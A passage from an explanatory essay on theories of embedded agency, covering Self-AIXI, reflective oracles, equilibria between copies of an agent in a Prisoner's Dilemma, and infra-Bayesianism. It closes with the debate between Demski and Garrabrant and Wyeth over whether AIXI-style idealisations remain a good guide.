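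Catt and colleagues' results suggest that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches that of AIXI, but the results assume that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it uses to predict its own actions. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class for which this assumption is true. The argument still relies on a technical condition about histories the agent wouldn't normally reach, and nobody has proved that this condition holds for any particular class.

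*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which researchers at Google and elsewhere published in November 2025, goes further by letting the two predictions depend on each other. Its agents consider whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, so an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Solomonoff's prior favours short descriptions, which makes such similarities likely. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing an unrelated second agent may take 1,000 more, while describing another copy of the first takes only a few.

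The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will match its choice with probability $s$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3s$ and defecting $5 - 4s$, so it should cooperate when $s$ is above about 0.71. A causal theorist rejects this calculation and defects, because the copy's choice doesn't depend causally on the agent's.

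The researchers prove that such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. In this equilibrium, every agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The researchers use reflective oracles to meet the condition on hypotheses for a class that includes all computable universes. The equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation, because an agent may keep a mistaken belief about what would follow from an action it never takes.

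Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, deals more directly with a world too large to model. A hypothesis here is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe one part of the world precisely and leave the rest open. For example, it can specify that every second bit is 0 and leave the other bits unspecified. It can then be true even if those other bits come from something far more complex than the agent. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected value over the set. If lever 1 gives an average reward of 0.6 and lever 2 an average somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, the agent pulls lever 1. This is the same caution as in Wyeth and Hutter's reading of missing probability as ignorance, and a critic may think it too pessimistic when the world contains no adversary. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) extends the approach to agents that regard themselves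 as part of the physical world.

### How much the gaps matter

Demski and Garrabrant think these gaps are central to understanding agency. They feel they understand how AIXI wins games, but an embedded agent can't hold even one complete hypothesis about its world. In their view, it also has to solve several problems "different in kind" from AIXI's, such as how to trust a more capable successor and how to keep its own parts from working against it. They expect the separation between agent and environment to become a worse approximation as AI systems become smarter.

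Wyeth expects the assumptions of action theory to be good most of the time in universes like ours. In *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, he recommends starting from them and correcting their flaws where needed. He points to their record in economics, finance and machine learning, and says he knows of no useful applications of policy theory in industry. So his standard for general intelligence is AIXI with some repairs.

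That record is good evidence about problems like the ones it comes from, such as Go, where the board doesn't respond to the player's reasoning. It is weaker evidence about agents that others can copy or inspect, because there have been few of them. But many of the puzzles depend on unusual conditions, such as a predictor with access to the player's program or an agent that can prove theorems about itself. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that people take the \$10 without difficulty, though they regard this as a sign that human decision-making does something nobody yet understands.

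Reflective oracles support Wyeth's view on one point, because they repair AIXI's self-reference problem while keeping Bayes' rule and most of the original framework. But an agent with a reflective oracle still considers every hypothesis in its class, which no physical part of a larger world could do. If Wyeth is right, real agents can approximate that process well enough for the ideal to remain a good guide. Demski and Garrabrant doubt this, because the guarantees that make the ideal attractive depend on the true world being among the hypotheses, and an agent that must invent hypotheses as it goes may never think of the right one.
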